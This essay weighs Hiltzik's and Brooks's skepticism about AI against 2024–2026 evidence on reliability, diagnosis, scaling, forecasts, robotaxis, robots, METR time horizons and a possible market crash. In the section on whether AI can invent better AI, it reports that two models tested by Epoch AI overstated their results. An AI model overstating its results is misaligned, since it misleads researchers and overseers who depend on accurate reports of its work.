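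In 2024, Hiltzik took some comfort from the thought that AI systems "can't accomplish much without having human partners at hand". That is no longer true of well-defined problems. Chandra and colleagues note that some people who prompted AI agents to solve open math problems had no formal mathematical expertise. In physics, however, they think people still have to choose the problems, because agents are poor at judging which problems are interesting and don't readily switch to a more tractable question when they get stuck. They say this is only their impression, and that other researchers may have had different experiences.

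### Can reason, but not every time

A correct proof shows that a system can reason, but not how often it is right. OpenAI needed only one valid proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, and the proof checker Lean would have rejected any invalid attempts. Someone who asks a chatbot about kiwis gets a single answer that no such program has checked.

The Apple team see a closer link between reliability and reasoning. When Desi Ivanova and colleagues criticized their statistics, Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that someone who truly understands a question should get it right every time, whatever names are in it. They accept that people slip up too, but think they rarely do so on sums this easy. By that standard, a model that answers a question correctly and later gets it wrong didn't understand it the first time either. This seems too strict. The physicists who made errors in their own calculations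 were surely reasoning, and I would call a model that usually solves a problem by valid steps unreliable rather than unable to reason.

Recent evidence supports Hiltzik on reliability. In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, with 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of each question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text. Kelly and colleagues deliberately made the questions hard for models by building them from ones that some model had already got wrong.

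That 86% is very close to the score at which Marcus would throw away his calculator, but his figure is the share of answers that are right, while the 86% counts a question as failed after a single wrong answer. A model that got 97% of its answers right, with its errors scattered at random, would get five in a row right only about 86% of the time. Still, anyone who relies on a model every day will eventually encounter its errors.

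*EarthRecord* (2026) found similar results for questions about satellite images. The researchers gave each model the same 226 questions three times. The six leading models each had between 11 and 28 questions, or roughly 5% to 12%, that they answered correctly on only one or two of the three tries. GPT-6 Luna, the lowest scorer, had 100 such questions.

The Intrinsic Perspective's *How AI's critics end up serving the AIs*, an essay about the models of 2022, calls critics' fixation on reliability a "category error". A person tries to get an answer right the first time, so a silly answer is evidence about that person's ability. A model can produce ten answers in a few seconds, and one good one may be enough. Judging a model by its best answer is reasonable when it writes proofs for Lean to check, but not when its output goes straight into use.

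Hiltzik's best example of the latter is Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text tool. Researchers found that Whisper inserted invented text, including references to violence, when transcribing about 1.4% of the audio segments they sampled. An invented sentence could end up in a court record or a transcript of a prisoner's phone call, and few people will replay the recording to check. OpenAI's updates in late 2023 reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. These errors are good evidence that a small error rate can do serious harm, but weak evidence about whether AI can think, because transcription takes little reasoning.

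His medical example holds up less well. In September 2024, Hiltzik wrote that AI systems "aren't 'intelligent' in any sense of the term" and often do badly at tasks that need human discernment, such as diagnosis. He cited a British comparison of 1,020 mammogram results, in which human experts found 18 cancers that an AI system missed, and the system found only two that the experts missed. Reading scans is a different task from answering questions, so the result was never strong evidence about chatbots.

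*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft, October 2026) describes a later, broader test of diagnosis, published in Science. Microsoft's MAI-DxO system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. The results contradict Hiltzik's broader claim about diagnosis, though they don't overturn the mammogram result, and specialists might have done better than the generalists.

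He concluded from the Apple study that people will almost always have to be "in the loop" when mistakes are dangerous. The advice is sound, since a system that gets 80% of emergency cases right still gets one in five wrong. But finding someone able to check its answers is difficult, because the physicians in Microsoft's study got more than half of those cases wrong.

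## Why does he expect slower progress than the companies promise, and what has happened since?

Hiltzik expects AI to progress more slowly than the companies promise for two main reasons. The launch of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 convinced him that scaling had stopped working. He also shares Brooks's view that new technologies nearly always take longer than their promoters say. Sixteen months after GPT-5's launch, there is enough evidence to check both.

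### The launch of GPT-5

Shortly before GPT-5 launched, Altman said that talking to the earlier GPT-4o was maybe like talking to a college student, while GPT-5 was like a "PhD-level expert" in any area. In *Say farewell to the AI bubble, and get ready for the crash* (August 2025), Hiltzik compared this promise with what users got. One user asked for a map of the United States with every state labeled and got one that included "Tonnessee", "Mississipo" and "West Wigina". Another asked for the names and pictures of the first 12 presidents and got only nine, among them "Gearge Washington" and "Thomason Jefferson". Hiltzik called GPT-5 a bust and wrote that it was "no better in math (or even worse)" than its predecessors.

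The misspellings on the map don't show that GPT-5 didn't know the names of the states, because ChatGPT used a separate image generator to draw pictures, and image generators at the time were bad at spelling. Users who needed an accurate map still had a valid complaint.

The claim about math is wrong, at least according to OpenAI's published scores. On the 2025 AIME, a competition for strong high school students, GPT-5 scored 94.6% without tools and the older o3 model scored 88.9%. On FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems written by mathematicians, GPT-5 scored 26.3% and o3 scored 15.8%. But the older o4-mini had already scored 92.7% on the AIME, so Hiltzik could fairly have said that GPT-5 was not a large improvement.

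Many users had a worse experience than those scores suggest. ChatGPT was supposed to switch automatically between a fast model and a slower one that reasons at length, but Altman admitted that the switch had broken on launch day, making GPT-5 seem "way dumber". OpenAI also withdrew its older models, then brought them back after complaints. These problems made for a bad launch, but they don't show that progress has halted.

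The nonprofit METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes, up from the previous best of 1 hour 50 minutes by xAI's Grok 4, according to METR figures posted in *tdko's Shortform* (2025) on the forum LessWrong. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated that time horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with about 210 days historically. He had thought 8 hours might be possible by then, so he too had seen less progress than in the most optimistic case. But progress had still sped up a little, which is hard to reconcile with Hiltzik's conclusion.

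### Did scaling fail?

Hiltzik thought GPT-5 had disproved the principle that more computing power and data would bring AGI closer. The industry was building data centers because of that principle, and Morgan Stanley had estimated they would cost about $3 trillion by 2028. Hiltzik wrote that if AI didn't scale up, most or all of that money would be wasted.

GPT-5 was a poor test of whether scaling has failed. The evidence for that would be a much bigger model that improved little. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released six months before GPT-5. They stress that they are very uncertain, because companies keep these figures secret. If they are right, GPT-5's modest gains are weak evidence of what a much bigger model could do.

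Hiltzik was partly right, though, that size would not deliver the next advances. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the growth in capabilities in recent years has come from better algorithms. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 operations, fewer than outsiders had typically estimated.

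But Hiltzik was wrong to treat scaling as the only way forward. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists four sources of progress he had expected to continue: the initial training on text, reinforcement learning (which rewards a model for correct answers), more computing time for each answer, and software that lets models act as agents. All four have kept working so far.

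The money is not necessarily wasted. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which require chips. Companies also need chips to serve their customers. The harder question for the industry is whether those customers will ever pay enough to cover the cost.

### "AI 2027"

Hiltzik cited "AI 2027" as an example of hype that continued after GPT-5's release. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published this scenario in April 2025. In it, a leading company automates its coding early in 2027, then its research, and has superintelligence by the end of the year. Hiltzik found this so "loopily over the top" that he asked the authors whether they meant it as a parody. They had not replied when his column appeared.

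AI 2027 was meant as a real forecast, and Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, have since graded it. In February 2026 they found that progress on the things they could measure was about 65% as fast as predicted. By July they had raised this estimate to about 75%. AI 2027 predicted that the best model would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue exceeded the forecast, reaching about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. At 65% of the predicted pace, the move from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected it between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

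If progress is running at two-thirds or three-quarters of the speed a scenario forecast, the scenario predicted progress too early, but that doesn't make it a parody. However, the grades cover only its early and least surprising predictions, so it could be nearly right about revenue in 2025 and still be completely wrong about superintelligence.

The forecasters have also changed their minds several times. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They use the term to mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers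 working without AI. They put the chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

Their biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. But outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

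The forecasters' own model is another reason for caution. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version put the chance of an acceleration as large as the one they now infer at under 4%. Revising a forecast after a surprise is sensible, but a model that was so wrong about this autumn could be just as wrong about 2027, in either direction.

### Brooks and his dated forecasts

Hiltzik trusts Brooks largely because Brooks puts dates on his predictions and then checks them in public. Brooks labels each prediction "by" a certain year, "no earlier than" a certain year, or "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050, when he will turn 95. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that his predictions had held up pretty well, though he had been "a little too optimistic".

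Brooks's predictions are scored more leniently than it seems, because a "no earlier than" prediction fails only if something happens early. He said there would be no permanent human colony on Mars before 2036, and he will be right if one is there in 2050 or never. He now calls that date wildly optimistic, but he still expects to mark the prediction as "not wrong". Such predictions are useful for identifying hype, but they are poor guides to when something will happen.

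Brooks's explanation for the delays is more useful than his score. Engineers usually solve the common cases first, so early demonstrations improve quickly and people assume the pace will continue. The remaining cases are rare but numerous, and each may need its own solution. In a comment on his 2019 essay *AGI Has Been Delayed*, Brooks wrote that average performance "does not include edge case performance", and that edge cases had held up self-driving cars.

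Experts with no car or robot to sell have made the same mistake. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. In his January 2025 scorecard, Brooks recalled this prediction and wrote, "We need more radiologists than ever."

He has been wrong about AI too, or at least early. In the January 2024 column, Hiltzik passed on his warning that another "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest, might be "just around the corner", but none has come in the almost three years since.

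### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are Brooks's strongest example. He collected 20 predictions about them that industry executives had made by 2017. By the end of 2025, the dates for 18 of them had passed, and none had come true.

His complaint about redefinition also comes from self-driving cars. The term originally meant cars that needed no human help, either from a driver or remotely. Waymo's cars have nobody at the wheel, but they request help from remote staff in situations the software can't resolve. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars sent more requests about dark traffic lights than the staff could handle, and stationary Waymos blocked intersections. Waymo also pays gig workers to close doors that passengers leave open. The company told Hiltzik that its technology always controls the car and that staff only choose among possible paths.

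Brooks has a point, but keeping the original definition also helps his own record. In 2018 he predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pickup and drop-off points before 2032. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He doesn't count the prediction as a miss because humans were in the loop, though a passenger would surely see it as one.

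In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks later agreed to count services like Waymo's as driverless taxis when judging his prediction that such taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. He still expects to be right. Waymo served five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to expand fivefold in 2027 to reach 50.

Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) has evidence for both sides. Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week. It found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. But on November 11, California barred its cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway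 rides nationwide, for the second time in 2026, but kept its cars running on city streets.

A road blocked by police cars is the kind of edge case Brooks has in mind. Hiltzik said in January 2026 that the march to full self-driving has "stalled". That is right if "full" means driving anywhere in any conditions, which he thinks may be decades away, but the word doesn't suit a service that carries so many people.

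Brooks argued in 2019 that AGI can't arrive before cars that drive themselves everywhere, because an AGI ought to be able to drive. Chris Urmson, who used to lead Google's self-driving project, expected such cars to take 30 to 50 years. Brooks had given 2200 as his date for AGI in a survey for a book, and later wished he had said 2300.

The argument works if AGI must do everything a person can. Otherwise, it assumes that a machine will master driving before harder intellectual work. AI has already proved theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades, while self-driving cars still struggle with roadworks, so AI might be able to do most office work before it masters driving.

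### Humanoid robots

By October 2025, Hiltzik thought that AI seemed to be reaching a "deployment plateau" and that investors had moved on to humanoid robots. He said videos of these robots are misleading. Folding clothes, for example, looks complicated but takes only moderate precision and does no harm if it goes wrong. Human hands have thousands of nerve endings that help them grip things, and robots have nothing comparable. Walking robots need powerful motors to stay upright, so they can injure anyone they fall on. Brooks advises people to stay at least three yards away from a full-sized one.

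In January 2026, Brooks added that humanoid robots had not demonstrated any practical work, but one has since done so. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) describes a humanoid robot that picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept, and a robot that fails one time in 25 still needs somebody nearby.

Brooks's other objections mostly still hold. A production line is much more orderly than a home, and the Mercedes test doesn't show that a robot can safely help an old person out of bed. He expects robot hands to remain "pathetic" compared with human ones beyond 2036. By mid-2026 he had seen no laboratory demonstration of a robot that could get around an ordinary cluttered house. He has a commercial interest, since his company Robust.AI sells a different kind of robot for warehouses, but he also spent decades building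 humanoids. To end poverty, as Musk promises, robots would have to do far more than the Mercedes test has shown.

### How fast has AI improved since?

Software has moved much faster. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. A rough check gives a similar figure. The best time horizon was about one hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours, which is about 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. The two time horizons aren't strictly comparable, because METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in between.

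Critics have long complained that the measure rests on too few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that only 14 tasks fell in the one-to-four-hour range, where the best models of 2025 were improving. In January 2026, METR (2026) acknowledged that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

Two reanalyses suggest the trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, though a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes.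 Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. All the progress since GPT-5 has been above 30 minutes, so this easy stretch can't explain it.

A model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks of that length, so it still isn't equivalent to an employee who works for 27 hours. The horizon shrinks if the user needs more reliability. GPT-5's was 25 minutes at an 80% success rate. METR (2026) also warned that its tasks are self-contained, while most human projects that last months require working with other people.

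Judgment is another weak point. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on math and code by automatically checking its answers, but nobody can check a choice of research direction that way. Sayash Kapoor, one of Hiltzik's sources on hype, said the results didn't surprise him.

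The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, comes closer to ordinary work. It tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time managed 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. A client would still reject most of its work, but the score rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, which people who took GPT-5 as a sign that progress had stalled would not have predicted.

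Forecasters have generally been too cautious. Todd found that over the previous 18 months superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic, and anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. Brooks's rule that everything takes longer than people think holds for the executives, but the size of the correction matters, since tripling a six-month forecast gives 18 months rather than decades.

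Some of the underestimates look smaller with hindsight. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports guessing in January that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, one model had already reached about 12 hours, and she thought her guess was much too conservative. METR's November figure was 27 hours, very close to her original guess.

### Can AI invent better AI?

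The shortest timelines require AI to find new ways of building AI, not just complete tasks that people set. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR had found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. They could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but still didn't fully solve the task.

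This is the best recent evidence for Brooks's view that the hardest part comes last. But it is only one problem, and AI can speed up research a great deal without inventing anything, by writing code and running experiments for people who have the ideas. The result is stronger evidence against fully automated research in the next few months than against steady acceleration.

### Growth, and the predicted crash

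For AI's economic effects, Hiltzik relies on Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, who expects AI to raise American productivity by only about 0.5% and GDP by about 1% over ten years. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu started from estimates that AI could affect about 20% of the work in the economy, that using it would be profitable for about 23% of that work within a decade, and, based on experiments, that it would cut costs there by about 14%. Multiplying the three gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.66%, which he lowered to about 0.5% because the experiments had covered relatively easy tasks.

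Acemoglu's method is clear, so anyone who disagrees can say which number is wrong. But the numbers come from studies of much weaker systems. If AI were profitable to use for twice as much of the work and saved twice as much on each task, the gain would be four times as large. The calculation also leaves out new products and scientific discoveries. His forecast is a reasonable estimate of what the AI of 2023 would do for productivity, but it isn't evidence that AI won't improve.

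Hiltzik told readers in his column to "get ready for the crash", and Alex Hanna told him that the market looked "very bubble-shaped". On November 5, 2026, the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5%, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Even after another fall on December 4, the Nasdaq stood at 24,187, about 14% higher than on the day his column came out.

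Even a real crash would not settle what the technology can do. Share prices can fall whenever investors expect less profit than they have already paid for. That could happen even if AI did excellent work, because competition could keep its price too low to cover the cost of the data centers. Hiltzik, who has written a history of the railroad barons, knows a precedent from the panic of 1893, after which railroads with about a quarter of the country's track went bankrupt even though the technology worked.

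In *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026), Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow the building of data centers. The worry about returns is close to Hiltzik's argument about wasted money. Evidence that customers were canceling because the models couldn't do the work would also support his doubts about the technology.
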